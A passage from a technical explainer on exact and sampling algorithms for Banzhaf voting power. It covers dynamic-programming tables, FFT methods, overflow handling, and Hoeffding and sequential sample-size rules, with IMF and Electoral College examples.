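| B (3) | 1 + x + x^2 + x^3 + x^4 + x^5 + x^6 + x^7 | x^3 to x^5: 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| C (2) | 1 + x + x^3 + 2x^4 + x^5 + x^7 + x^8 | x^4 to x^5: 2 + 1 | 3 |
| D (1) | 1 + x^2 + x^3 + x^4 + x^5 + x^6 + x^7 + x^9 | x^5: 1 | 1 |

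Filling the table takes at most n × q additions and space for q numbers. According to *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Almost Linear Time* (2026), this is still the standard exact method for counting the sets of items that fit within a weight limit. Losing coalitions are such sets, with a limit of q − 1.

Even when the weights have thirty digits, only a few different totals may occur, and the program should then store only those totals. Aziz and Paterson cite a bound of n² × C steps from Bilbao and colleagues, where C is the number of totals that occur.

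### One table for all voters

Building a new table for each voter takes about n² × q steps in total. Uno's method takes about n × q steps for all voters together.

*Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (Kurz, 2016) gives a simple way to do this. The program builds one table that includes all voters, then removes each voter from it separately. If d(x) is the number of coalitions with x votes that exclude voter i, then d(x) = c(x) − d(x − w_i), where d is 0 for negative totals. For voter A, the entries c(0) to c(5) are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. The first four stay the same because a coalition with fewer than four votes cannot include A. The last two each become 2 − 1 = 1. Adding d(2) to d(5) gives 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5 swings. Removing a voter takes at most q subtractions, and voters with equal weights share one calculation.

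Kurz also shortens the table when the quota is more than half of the total votes. A motion passes as long as the votes against it total at most C − q, where C is the sum of all the weights. The program can therefore count the coalitions that vote against, and the table needs only C − q + 1 entries instead of q. In the small game C − q is 4, and A is decisive when the others cast one to four votes against, which again happens in five ways. With an 85% quota, the table is 5.67 times shorter.

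### The Electoral College

The Electoral College has 51 voters and a quota of 270, so building its table takes at most 51 × 270 = 13,770 additions, whereas enumeration would have to check 2^50 coalitions for a single voter. The voters have only 21 different weights, so removing one voter of each weight from the table takes at most another 21 × 270 = 5,670 subtractions.

The table below shows some of Matsui and Matsui's results for the 1990s apportionment. The last column is the index per electoral vote.

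| Electoral votes | Number of members | β | β per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 1 | 0.46645 | 0.00864 |
| 33 | 1 | 0.25959 | 0.00787 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.25121 | 0.00785 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.19386 | 0.00775 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.11496 | 0.00766 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.06104 | 0.00763 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.02285 | 0.00762 |

For most states, power was almost proportional to votes, but the largest state had about 13% more power per vote than the smallest ones. Dividing its index by the sum of all 51 indices, about 4.19, gives it a normalised share of 11.1%, compared with 10.0% of the votes.

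These indices measure the power of states voting as blocs, and a citizen's power also depends on the chance of deciding the state's own result. The indices don't describe a current election, because later censuses have changed the weights. Recomputing the table with the new weights takes well under a second.

### From n × q to q log q

In November 2025, *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, by Naonori Kakimura and Yoshihiko Terai, reduced the number of steps needed to compute the voting power of all voters to about n + q log q. Their method has three stages and relies on the fast Fourier transform, which multiplies two polynomials with d coefficients each in about d log d steps instead of d².

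1. Compute the coefficients c(0) to c(q − 1) of the generating function. Taking logarithms turns the product of all the voters' factors into a sum. The logarithm of 1 + x^w is x^w − x^(2w)/2 + x^(3w)/3 and so on, which has at most q/w terms below x^q. Voters with equal weights share one such series, so adding them all up takes at most q/1 + q/2 + q/3 + ... steps, or about q log q. A fast method for exponentials of power series, based on the Fourier transform, then turns the sum back into the product.
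2. Compute the running totals g(x) = c(0) + c(1) + ... + c(x). This takes q additions.
3. For each different weight w, take the voter out of the running totals with the alternating sum G(x) = g(x) − g(x − w) + g(x − 2w) − ..., which stops when the argument becomes negative. The number of swings is G(q − 1) − G(q − w − 1). Each weight takes about q/w steps, so all the weights together again take about q log q.

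In the small game, the running totals g(0) to g(5) are 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. For voter A, G(5) = 9 − 2 = 7 and G(1) = 2, so A has 7 − 2 = 5 swings. For voter C, G(5) = 9 − 5 + 2 = 6 and G(3) = 5 − 2 = 3, so C has 6 − 3 = 3 swings.

Kakimura and Terai divide the number of swings by 2^n, so their figures have to be doubled to give β.

The new method takes fewer steps than n × q when the quota has fewer binary digits than there are voters, which is true of most large bodies. But a step of a Fourier transform takes longer than an addition, so the simple table is likely to be better for any problem it finishes in seconds. For the Electoral College, the bound falls from 13,770 steps to roughly 2,200, but the time saved would be too small to notice.

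### Counts too large for the machine

All these step counts treat an addition as one step, however long the numbers are. The table's entries count coalitions and can be as large as 2^n, so they can have up to about n binary digits. Kakimura and Terai point out that an exact answer can therefore take up to n times as many steps as their bound gives. In practice the extra factor is closer to n/64, because an ordinary processor adds 64 binary digits at a time.

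A program that doesn't handle overflow can give wrong answers without warning. When a count reaches 2^64, the usual whole-number arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 2^64. For example, with 101 voters holding one vote each and a quota of 51, the true index is about 0.08. The overflowed count is less than 2^64, so dividing it by 2^100 gives an index below 0.000000000015. If the program uses signed numbers, counts can also become negative.

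Floating-point numbers don't overflow at these sizes, but they keep only 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. Building the table only adds positive numbers, so the relative errors stay tiny. Removing a voter is riskier because each subtraction passes on the error of an earlier entry. An error made where the counts are largest, near half of all the votes, carries over at full size to the much smaller counts near a high quota. A powerless voter can then end up with a small positive or negative index. The program can avoid this by counting "no" votes, so that it never reaches the middle of the table, or by rebuilding the table without the voter, which needs no subtraction.

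The exact remedy is to do the whole calculation several times, each time keeping only remainders after division by a different prime number, so that all the numbers stay short. By the Chinese remainder theorem, these remainders determine the true count if the product of the primes exceeds the largest possible count. For voter A in the small game, the primes 3 and 7 are enough, because their product, 21, exceeds the 16 possible coalitions. The count leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 5 when divided by 7, and the only number from 0 to 20 with these remainders is 5.

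The simple table only adds and subtracts, so it works with any primes. The Fourier transform method also divides by whole numbers up to q − 1, where q is the quota. Division by a multiple of the prime is impossible in this arithmetic, so every prime must be at least q. Kakimura and Terai give the condition for each prime α as q < α ≤ n, where n is the number of voters. The upper limit looks like a misprint, since no number satisfies the condition when q is larger than n, as it is in the Electoral College. Otherwise, the primes only need to be small enough for the machine to multiply remainders quickly, and numerous enough for their product to exceed 2^n.

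Two checks catch most mistakes of this kind. If the table covers every total from 0 to C, its entries must add up to 2^n. The voters' swing counts must also be all even or all odd. To see why, suppose W coalitions win and L of them don't include voter i. Each of those L coalitions also wins if voter i joins, so the voter has (W − L) − L = W − 2L swings, which is even exactly when W is. In the small game, 7 coalitions win and the counts are 5, 3, 3 and 1, all odd.

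### The International Monetary Fund

The Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had 188 members when Kurz studied it. Each had the same number of basic votes, plus more in proportion to its financial stake. Kurz knew of no earlier exact calculation for the whole board. The members can form about 4 × 10^56 coalitions, which is too many to enumerate, but their weights in early 2016 added up to only 3,572,928.

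With the 85% quota that the IMF uses for some decisions, the full table has about three million entries, and the shorter table of no votes has 535,940. Kurz's program took 4.73 seconds to build the first and 0.67 seconds to build the second on a laptop processor. It used the three largest primes below 2^63, whose product is large enough for 188 voters. This method was about six times as fast as using a general-purpose library for long numbers. Computing the Banzhaf indices of all 188 members took less than three seconds. The Shapley–Shubik indices took almost seven minutes, because the program must also track the size of each coalition, which makes the table up to n times as large.

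Kurz estimates that computing the Banzhaf indices for a body of 1,000 members with similar weights would take 16 primes and about eight minutes. He also reduces excess weights before starting. A member whose weight exceeds C − q has a veto, and votes beyond C − q + 1 make no difference, so the program can subtract the surplus from both the member's weight and the quota.

The table below gives vote shares and Kurz's normalised Banzhaf shares for selected members. The 2016 weights date from 17 February, when members were still paying for an agreed increase in their stakes. The United States therefore had an unusually large share of the votes, and the 2016 columns reflect a temporary situation.

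| Member | Votes, 2015 | Power at 85%, 2015 | Power at 50%, 2015 | Votes, 2016 | Power at 85%, 2016 | Power at 50%, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.741% | 2.851% | 24.264% | 23.258% | 3.198% | 45.408% |
| Japan | 6.230% | 2.851% | 5.494% | 8.655% | 3.198% | 4.103% |
| Germany | 5.808% | 2.850% | 5.172% | 4.106% | 3.173% | 2.890% |
| France | 4.290% | 2.842% | 3.888% | 3.035% | 3.057% | 2.212% |
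| Tuvalu | 0.030% | 0.049% | 0.027% | 0.030% | 0.050% | 0.022% |

At the 85% quota, the United States and Japan appear to have equal power only because their shares are rounded to three decimal places. Their exact swing counts differ, and only the United States has a veto. In 2016, only France and the United Kingdom, which had the same number of votes, had exactly equal power. Anyone checking whether two voters have equal power should compare the whole-number swing counts rather than the rounded shares.

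The near-tie between the United States and Japan is real, however. When every member votes by coin toss, an 85% majority is rare and needs almost all the large members, so nearly every winning coalition would fail without Japan, just as it would without the United States. The Shapley–Shubik index separates the two countries clearly, with 20.6% for the United States and 10.3% for Japan in 2016.

The normalised shares also don't show how small the absolute indices are at this quota. The United States belongs to every winning coalition, so its number of swings equals the number of winning coalitions, which Kurz gives as about 4.5 × 10^51 for 2016. Dividing by 2^187 gives β = 0.000023, which means the United States is decisive in about one vote in 43,500. The calculation is correct, but under its assumptions the board almost never approves anything.

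Because each run takes only seconds, Kurz could repeat the calculation for 1,001 quotas between 0% and 100%. The power shares of the five largest members changed sharply with the quota between about 25% and 75%. The United States gained most from quotas near 50%, while Japan, with the 2016 weights, would have done best at about 65%.

### Splitting the voters into two halves

The table is impractical for weights like 1,000,000,007 and 998,244,353 because it would need billions of entries. For up to about 60 voters, a method by Klinz and Woeginger, based on an idea Horowitz and Sahni published in 1974, works with any weights. It finds the swings of voter i in four steps.

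1. Divide the other voters into two halves.
2. List the vote totals of all the coalitions within each half.
3. Sort both lists.
4. For each total a in the first list, count the totals b in the second list for which a + b lies between q − w_i and q − 1.

Because the lists are sorted, the totals that qualify in the last step are consecutive in the second list. As a increases, both ends of this range move in only one direction, so a single pass through the lists is enough.

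For voter A in the small game, the other voters can be split into B alone, with possible totals 0 and 3, and C with D, with possible totals 0, 1, 2 and 3. A has a swing whenever the two totals add up to a number from 2 to 5. A total of 0 from B works with 2 or 3 from C and D, and a total of 3 works with 0, 1 or 2, so A has five swings.

Aziz and Paterson give the cost for all n voters as about n² × 2^(n/2) steps. If the Electoral College had thirty-digit weights, each list for one state would have 2^25 entries, about 34 million, compared with 2^50 coalitions. Memory usually runs out before time does. Even if every total fits in 64 bits, each list has about a billion entries and needs more than 8 gigabytes with 61 voters, and more than 8 terabytes with 81. Schroeppel and Shamir showed how to search for a subset with a given sum in the same time while storing only about 2^(n/4) entries. Their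 method generates the sorted lists piece by piece. It should also work for counting swings, which only requires reading both lists in order.

In 2008, Aziz and Paterson listed beating n² × 2^(n/2) steps for general weighted games as an open problem. In October 2026, researchers beat 2^(n/2) for a related problem, subset sum, which asks whether some of the given numbers add up to a target. Li and Ye (2026), in *Subset Sum via Partial Match*, solve it in about 2^((1/2 − 1/450,000)n) steps. They also describe an OpenAI preprint, dated 4 October 2026, with an algorithm that needs about 2^(0.49n) steps.

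These results apply to the question of whether a voter has any power, which for a voter with one vote is a subset sum problem. But the Banzhaf index requires the number of solutions, and neither result is stated for counting. Li and Ye write each possible solution as a sum of two parts in many ways, discard most of the parts at random, and rely on at least one way surviving. This finds a solution if there is one, but it doesn't directly count the solutions. For the index itself, 2^(n/2) is still the figure to plan with.

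The practical gain would be small. With 100 numbers, ignoring constant factors, Li and Ye's exponent cuts the number of steps by about 0.015%, and OpenAI's cuts it by half.

### Rules without a single list of weights

A decision diagram is a compact record of the ways a vote can go. It takes the voters in a fixed order and branches on each one's yes or no, but merges situations in which the remaining votes would have the same effect on the result. In the small game, A, B and C can vote in eight ways, which lead to only three situations: the motion has passed (AB, AC or ABC voted yes), it has failed, or it depends on D (only B and C voted yes). A program can count the swings by working through the merged situations, so the time depends on the size of the diagram rather than the number of coalitions.

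Bolus applied this technique to power indices in 2011, both for weighted games and for rules with several lists of weights. A diagram can stay small even when the weights have many digits, because it records only what the remaining voters can still change. It can also grow exponentially. Its size can depend on the order of the voters, and you have to build the diagram to find out how large it is.

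A rule may require a coalition to meet several quotas at once, for instance a majority of members who also represent most of the population. Kurz extends the table to such rules by giving it one dimension per quota. Two quotas of 1,000 need about a million entries and three need a billion, so it is best to describe the rule with as few lists of weights as possible.

Some problems look difficult but have enough symmetry for a formula. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) studies groups of classifiers, programs that assign items to categories, where each group chooses its answer by voting. A classifier's Banzhaf value measures its contribution to the group's accuracy as the average change in score when it joins a random subset of the others. A subset scores 1 if most of its classifiers give the right answer, 1/2 if they tie, and 0 if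 it is empty or in any other case. Since the score can be 1/2 and can fall when a classifier joins, this is not a weighted voting game, and the usual algorithms don't apply.

With two categories, however, only the numbers of right and wrong classifiers matter. If n₋ of the n classifiers are wrong about an item, each classifier that is right has the value

(C(n, n₋) + 1) / 2^n,

where C(n, n₋) is the number of ways to choose n₋ classifiers from n. With two right and one wrong, each right classifier has a value of (3 + 1)/8 = 1/2. A similar formula gives the wrong one −1/4. Sarpe and colleagues compute the values of all the classifiers in a number of steps proportional to n for each item, and with ℓ categories the cost is about n × ℓ². They consider only unweighted votes and describe the extension to weighted ones as non-trivial.

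### Which method for which body

Δ, the length of the shorter table, is the smaller of q and C − q + 1. The size limits are rough figures for one ordinary computer.

| Voting body | Method | Steps for all voters | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 30 voters, any rule | full enumeration | up to n × 2^n | n counters |
| Any number of voters with k different weights, k small | grouping by weight | about k × (n/k)^k | very little |
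| Whole-number weights, n × Δ up to about 10^11 | table of vote totals | n × Δ, times about n/64 for exact counts | Δ counts of up to n binary digits |
| Whole-number weights, thousands of voters and a quota in the millions | fast Fourier transform | n + q log q, times up to n for exact counts | about q counts |
| Up to about 60 voters, long and varied weights | two sorted halves | about n² × 2^(n/2) | about 2^(n/2) totals |
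| Several quotas, or no weights at all | decision diagram, or a table with one dimension per quota | depends on the size of the diagram or table | the diagram or table |
| More than about 80 long and varied weights | none in general; estimate by random sampling | – | – |

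## Estimating the index by random sampling

No exact method works in general for more than about 80 voters with long and varied weights, or for a large body whose voting rule we can only query. Random sampling works in both cases, but its results are not certain. Matsui and Matsui described the estimator in their survey, and Bachrach and colleagues worked out how many samples a given accuracy requires.

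### Toss, check, count

The procedure of Bachrach and colleagues estimates the index of one voter i.

1. Choose the permitted absolute error ε and the failure probability δ, and calculate the number of samples k = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), rounded up.
2. Toss a fair coin for every voter except i. The voters who get heads vote yes.
3. Check whether this coalition loses without voter i and wins with voter i. If it does, add one to a counter X.
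4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k samples.
5. Report X/k as the estimate, with the interval from X/k − ε to X/k + ε.

In a weighted game, step 3 requires adding up the yes votes only once per sample. Under any other rule, it requires two coalition queries per sample, one with voter i and one without.

The estimate is unbiased, which means its average over all possible runs equals the true index. Each sample adds one to X with probability β_i and zero otherwise, so it adds β_i on average. The k samples together add kβ_i on average, and dividing by k gives β_i.

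In the earlier experiment with four samples for voter D, no single run can give the true index of 1/8, but the average of the possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 1/8. Sampling gives unbiased estimates of β in this sense, but not of the normalised index, because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is usually biased.

### The number of samples for an absolute error

The formula in step 1 comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For k independent random quantities that all lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average differs from its expected value by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2kε²). Here the quantities are the zeros and ones from the samples, and the expected value is β_i.

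To keep the failure probability at or below δ, it is enough to choose k so that 2e^(−2kε²) ≤ δ. Dividing by 2 and taking logarithms gives 2kε² ≥ ln(2/δ), and therefore

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln(40) is 3.689, and dividing by 0.0002 gives 18,445 samples.

| Failure probability δ | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 18,445 | 1,844,440 |
| 0.001 | 1,521 | 38,005 | 3,800,452 |
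| 0.000001 | 2,902 | 72,544 | 7,254,329 |

Each additional decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many samples. Cutting the chance that the estimate falls outside its error margin from one in 20 to one in a million takes only about four times as many.

The formula also gives the margin of error for a published estimate based on k samples, which is √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)). With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is about 0.014.

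The number of voters n does not appear in the formula, just as the size of a country hardly affects the accuracy of an opinion poll with a given number of respondents. But each sample still requires n − 1 coin tosses and about as many additions. For 100 voters with thirty-digit weights, a computer can make the 1.8 million or so tosses for 18,445 samples in well under a second. The exact method of two sorted halves would need lists of about 2^50 entries for the same voters.

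For the Electoral College, sampling is slower than exact calculation. Estimating one state's index to within 0.01 would take 922,250 coin tosses, while computing the exact table takes at most 13,770 additions. Because the exact values are known, the Electoral College is still a good place to check the formulas' predictions.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any β, so its bound must cover the worst case, β = 1/2, where the samples vary most. The typical error of the estimate, measured by its standard deviation, is √(β(1 − β)/k). For the largest state in the 1990s apportionment, with β = 0.466, this is 0.0037 after 18,445 samples. For a state with three electoral votes and β = 0.023, it is 0.0011, so the error bound of 0.01 is about nine times the standard deviation.

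*Approximation of Banzhaf indices and its application to voting games* (Acharya, Mukherjee and Sahoo, 2018) gives two ways to exploit this. The first is an interval whose width depends on the variation among the samples. For the small state, it would extend about 0.002 either side of the estimate, instead of 0.01. The second is an upper bound of e^(−kε²/(2β + ε)) on the chance of overestimating β by ε or more. For a voter whose index is at most 0.023, about 2,100 samples keep that chance below 2.5% at ε = 0.01. Choosing the number of samples this way requires an upper limit on β before sampling starts.

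The interval based on the observed variation relies on the bell curve as an approximation, so its confidence level is only approximate. Bachrach and colleagues rejected such intervals because the small errors accumulate when one estimates the index for many voters. The approximation also breaks down when swings are rare. If the sample contains no swings, it shows no variation, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. It is reasonable to use Hoeffding's interval until a few dozen swings have turned up, and this one after that.

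### The number of samples for a relative error

An absolute error of 0.01 is a relative error of 2% for the largest state and 44% for the smallest ones. Comparing small voters, or reporting an index to a given number of significant figures, requires setting the relative error r instead of the absolute error.

Among k samples, the expected number of swings is kβ, with a standard deviation of √(kβ(1 − β)). Dividing the second number by the first gives a typical relative error of √((1 − β)/(kβ)). For large k, the number of swings follows a bell curve closely, and 95% of outcomes then lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected value. Setting 1.96 times the typical relative error equal to r and solving for k gives

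k ≈ 3.84(1 − β)/(r²β), or roughly 3.84/(r²β) when β is small.

The relative error depends almost entirely on the number of swings, kβ. An error of 10% takes about 384 swings, and 1% takes about 38,400. When β is ten times smaller, getting the same number of swings takes ten times as many samples.

The next table applies this to four voters whose exact indices are known, with r = 0.1 and 95% confidence. The last column shows the sample size required under Hoeffding's formula with ε = β/10.

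| Voter | β | Samples, 3.84(1 − β)/(r²β) | Samples, Hoeffding with ε = rβ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest state, Electoral College | 0.466 | 440 | 850 |
| State with three electoral votes | 0.023 | 16,400 | 353,000 |
| Non-permanent member, Security Council | 0.0051 | 74,500 | 7.0 million |
| United States, IMF at the 85% quota | 0.000023 | 16.7 million | 350 billion |

The sample size given by Hoeffding's formula grows with 1/β² because the formula does not account for the lower variance of rare events. The formula is a poor guide to relative accuracy for all but the largest voters.

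### Sampling until enough swings have turned up

The formula for a relative error contains β, the index being estimated. A cautious guess at β does not solve this problem. Chen (2007), in *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means*, points out that no fixed number of samples can guarantee a relative error unless a positive lower limit for the index is known. For example, 16,400 samples is the right number for a small state in the Electoral College, but for the United States in the IMF at the 85% quota, the expected number of swings in that many samples is 0.38. There is a 69% probability of no swings, in which case the estimate is 0 and the relative error is 100%.

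Since the accuracy depends on the number of swings, one can fix that number in advance and keep sampling until it is reached. Dagum, Karp and colleagues (1995) turned this idea into a stopping rule with an accuracy guarantee in *An optimal algorithm for Monte Carlo estimation*.

1. Choose r and δ, and let m be the smallest whole number that is at least 1 + 4(e − 2)(1 + r) ln(2/δ)/r², where e is 2.718...
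2. Draw samples until m of them are swings, and let T be the number of samples drawn.
3. Report m/T as the estimate.

For r = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1,166.8, so m is 1,167. The expected number of samples is m/β, or about 2,500 for the largest state and 51,000 for a state with three electoral votes. The program needs no advance estimate of β because it runs longer when swings are rare.

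This works for every β because the standard deviation of the wait between swings never exceeds the average wait. The average wait is 1/β samples, and the standard deviation is √(1 − β)/β. The average of m waits therefore has a relative error of at most about 1/√m.

According to Chen, the proof by Dagum and colleagues has a gap. Their rule is still safe, because he proved that a smaller number of swings is enough. Other rules reach the same guarantee with fewer swings, as the following table shows for r = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

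| Rule | Swings needed | Expected samples at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Dagum and colleagues | 1,167 | 23,340 |
| Chen, explicit formula | 839 | 16,780 |
| Chen, sharper condition for yes-or-no samples | 752 | 15,040 |
| Huber | 385 | 7,700 |

Huber's rule is in Huber (2013), *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*. With every sample, the program also draws a random number from the exponential distribution with mean 1 and adds it to a running total R. When m swings have turned up, it reports (m − 1)/R. The added random numbers give the relative error exactly the same distribution for every β, so one can compute the necessary m directly instead of using a general inequality that gives a larger m than needed. Huber also calculated that someone who already knew that β was 0.05 would need 7,299 samples, so not knowing the index in advance adds only about 5% to the number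 of samples.

This rule is less efficient for large indices, because the exponential numbers keep varying even when nearly every sample is a swing. *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (Huber, 2022) uses a rough first estimate to choose how many swings to collect for a second, precise one. With β = 0.5, r = 0.01 and δ = 0.000001, the two stages together need 147,568 swings instead of 239,268. With β = 0.1, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, they need 671 instead of 661, so for most voters the simpler rule is just as good.

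The estimate m/T is too high on average, especially when m is small. For example, stopping at the first swing gives an average estimate of 0.30 for a voter with β = 1/8. At m = 1,167 the bias is less than 0.1% of the index, and reporting (m − 1)/(T − 1) instead removes it.

Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough, instead of following these rules, can end the sampling too early. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, warn that rules based on relative precision can stop too early if the average is large compared with the variation observed so far. For the largest state in the Electoral College, there is a 22% probability that the first two samples are both swings. The observed variation is then zero, so the interval has no width, and the program stops and reports an index of 1.

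Sampling until a fixed number of swings has occurred avoids this, but it never stops if the voter has no power. A practical program therefore needs an upper limit on the number of samples.

### Many voters from the same samples

When 51 indices are estimated at 95% confidence each, as many as two or three of the intervals will miss the true value on average. To make a statement about all the estimates at once, Bachrach and colleagues divide the allowed failure probability δ equally among the n voters. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so if each estimate misses with probability at most δ/n, the chance that any of them misses is at most δ.

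Replacing δ by δ/n in Hoeffding's formula gives k ≥ ln(2n/δ)/(2ε²). For 51 voters, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is ln(2040)/0.0002, or about 38,100 samples. That is about twice the number for a single voter, and 1,000 voters would need only about 53,000.

Bachrach and colleagues count these samples separately for each voter, for a total of about 1.94 million with 51 voters. But adding up the chances of error doesn't require the estimates to be independent, so all the voters can share the same 38,100 samples. For each sample, the program tosses a coin for every voter, including the one whose index it is estimating, and then counts the yes votes, T.

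If the motion passes, the program finds the decisive voters the same way full enumeration does. If the motion fails, every no voter with at least q − T votes is decisive.

A voter's own coin doesn't affect whether that voter is decisive, so each sample can be used for every voter. In the game with quota 6 and weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, suppose A and D get heads. Their weights total 5, one short of the quota, so B and C are both decisive and the sample counts as a swing for each.

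Using the same sampled coalitions for every voter cuts the work for a weighted game by a factor of about n, because the program adds up each coalition's votes only once. The saving is smaller when the program can only query whether a given coalition wins. With 51 voters, it then needs up to 52 queries per sample, one for the sampled coalition and one for each voter added or removed, compared with 102 for separate samples.

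The rule of Dagum and colleagues can also be applied to the same samples for every voter. With δ/51 in place of δ, it requires 2,410 swings per voter for a relative error of 10%. The program runs until the least powerful voter has that many swings, which takes a little over 105,000 samples in the Electoral College.

Intervals for several voters also allow a ranking. If none of the intervals overlap, the order of the estimates is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. Drawing more samples will not separate the intervals of voters with equal power. Such a ranking is mainly useful for rules without weights, since in a weighted game a voter with more votes never has less power than one with fewer. The Electoral College illustrates how many samples a ranking can require. States with different numbers of electoral votes differ in β by at least 0.0076, and ε must be no more than a quarter of that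 to be sure that their intervals separate, which takes about a million shared samples.

### How the estimates performed in small games

Bachrach and colleagues tested their procedure on random weighted games with 10 to 13 voters. They drew the weights either uniformly from 1 to 20 or from a bell curve with mean 10 and a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3. They chose the quota at random between a quarter and three quarters of all the votes, and set ε and δ to 0.025 or 0.05. For each game they computed the exact indices, ran the sampling procedure 10,000 times, and recorded the average error and the share of estimates that missed by more than ε.

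In the eight listed games, the average error for the Banzhaf index was about 0.004 to 0.006 when ε was 0.025, and about 0.008 to 0.011 when ε was 0.05. These errors are about a sixth to a quarter of ε. At most 0.2% of the estimates were off by more than ε, well below the 2.5% or 5% permitted under the chosen δ.

Part of that margin comes from comparing the average error with the error limit, ε. Even at β = 1/2, an estimate based on Hoeffding's number of samples has an average error of less than 0.3ε, so a factor of more than three was guaranteed. The low share of misses is better evidence that the formula calls for more samples than necessary.

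When they repeated the test with fewer samples, a quarter of Hoeffding's number was enough to keep the share of misses below δ in most games, but one game needed 44%. For ε = δ = 0.05, a quarter is about 185 samples instead of 738.

The formula for the standard deviation predicts a saving of this size. For twelve equal voters and quotas from 3 to 9, β averages about 0.14, where the bell-curve approximation requires a quarter as many samples as Hoeffding's bound. The estimates of the Shapley–Shubik index were slightly more accurate, and Bachrach and colleagues suggest this is because the index is less sensitive to changes in the weights. A simpler explanation may be that it always averages 1/12 for twelve voters, and smaller probabilities produce less variation.

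Acharya and colleagues tested sampling on 18 member states of the European Union, under a rule that combined quotas for votes, population and number of states. With ε = δ = 0.01, every estimated share was within 0.00033 of the exact one. But they compared normalised shares and averaged 20 runs, which would total about 530,000 samples if each run used Hoeffding's number. The test therefore provides little evidence about how often a single run misses β by more than 0.01.

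Neither test shows how sampling performs in large bodies. Bachrach and colleagues caution that they tried only some kinds of game and that others may need more samples. The more basic problem is that their measure of success becomes easier to meet as the body grows. With 10,001 equal voters and a simple majority, β is about 0.008. Even an estimate of 0 would always be within the allowed absolute error of 0.05, so a test like theirs would find no failures. Yet 738 samples would contain only about six swings, and the typical relative error would be about 40%.

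The games also left out the conditions that make an index small in a body of modest size. No quota exceeded three quarters of the votes, compared with 85% at the IMF, and no voter had more than 20 times the weight of another. The games had at most 13 voters because the reference values were computed directly from the definitions. Using the table of vote totals instead would make it possible to run the same experiment on the Electoral College or the IMF and measure the relative error.

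## Getting more accuracy from the same samples

Drawing more samples improves accuracy only slowly. Extracting more information from each sampled coalition, or removing some of the noise from the estimates afterwards, often achieves the same gain with less computation.

### Testing every voter on one coalition

In a weighted game, the vote total of one sampled coalition shows which of the n voters are decisive, so the same coalition can be used for all of them. This takes about 2n steps, whereas sampling a separate coalition for each voter takes about n².

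Sharing samples between voters links the errors in their estimates, though it doesn't make any single estimate less accurate. If the sample contains unusually many close votes, most of the estimates come out too high. Normalised shares are less affected because these errors partly cancel in the division.

The web page *Banzhaf Power Index* includes a C program that applies shared sampling to the Electoral College with the weights from the 1990 census. It drew 4.29 billion coalitions in a little under 25 hours, whereas the exact table takes fewer than 20,000 additions. Accuracy depends on the number of swings in the sample, not on the share of all coalitions it covers, which was only about two in every million. Even a state with three electoral votes had about 49 million swings, so the typical relative error was 0.014%. The page's author nevertheless suspected that the sample was too small,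 on the view that it should cover some minimum percentage of all coalitions.

The results confirm this. To compare individual citizens, the page divides each state's index by the square root of its population. It reports that a Californian had 3.344 times the power of a Montanan, and the exact indices give 3.345.

The program could have reached this accuracy with half the samples by counting both ways a state can be decisive. Under the page's definition, a state counts only when it belongs to a winning coalition that would lose without it. A state is also decisive when it is outside a losing coalition that would win if the state joined, and this happens just as often.

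### Subtracting one average from another

Much of the recent work on estimating the Banzhaf index comes from machine learning, where the "voters" are the examples used to train a model or the input features it uses to make a prediction. The value of a coalition of examples is the accuracy of a model trained on them alone, so evaluating a single coalition can mean training a model from scratch. Measuring how much each of n examples changes one coalition's value then means training n + 1 models.

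*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) proposes an estimator that needs only one query per sample yet uses every sample for every voter.

1. Draw k coalitions, tossing a coin for every voter, and query each one once.
2. For voter i, compute the average result of the coalitions that include i.
3. Subtract the average result of the coalitions that exclude i.

In the game with quota 6 and weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, six of the eight coalitions with A win and one of the eight without A does, so A's index is 6/8 − 1/8 = 5/8. For D, the counts are four and three, so the index is 1/8. The subtraction works because voter i's coin is independent of the others, so the other voters behave the same way on average in both groups. Wang and Jia prove that, in a family of indices that includes the Shapley–Shubik index, only the Banzhaf index is the difference between two plain averages of this kind.

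The drawback is more noise. Testing for swings gives an estimate with variance (squared standard deviation) β(1 − β)/k, or about β/k for a small index.

For the difference of averages, let p₁ be the probability that a motion passes when voter i votes yes, and p₀ the probability when i votes no, so that β = p₁ − p₀. Each group contains about k/2 samples, and the variances of the two averages add up to

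2[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)]/k.

If the rule passes half of all motions, p₁ is 1/2 + β/2 and p₀ is 1/2 − β/2. The expression simplifies to (1 − β²)/k, or about 1/k. Dividing this by β(1 − β)/k shows that the difference of averages needs 1 + 1/β times as many samples as testing for swings. Most coalitions pass or fail regardless of what a small voter does, so their results add noise to the averages but no information about that voter.

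In a weighted game, testing for swings is therefore always the better choice, because the program can find them from the vote total without evaluating more coalitions. If the program can only ask whether a given coalition wins, each test takes one query. It needs to test only the members of a winning coalition or the voters outside a losing one, so a sample takes a little over n/2 queries on average, or about 29 for the Electoral College.

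The table shows how many samples and queries it takes to reduce the standard deviation of the estimate to 10% of the index. For the difference of averages, the two numbers are the same.

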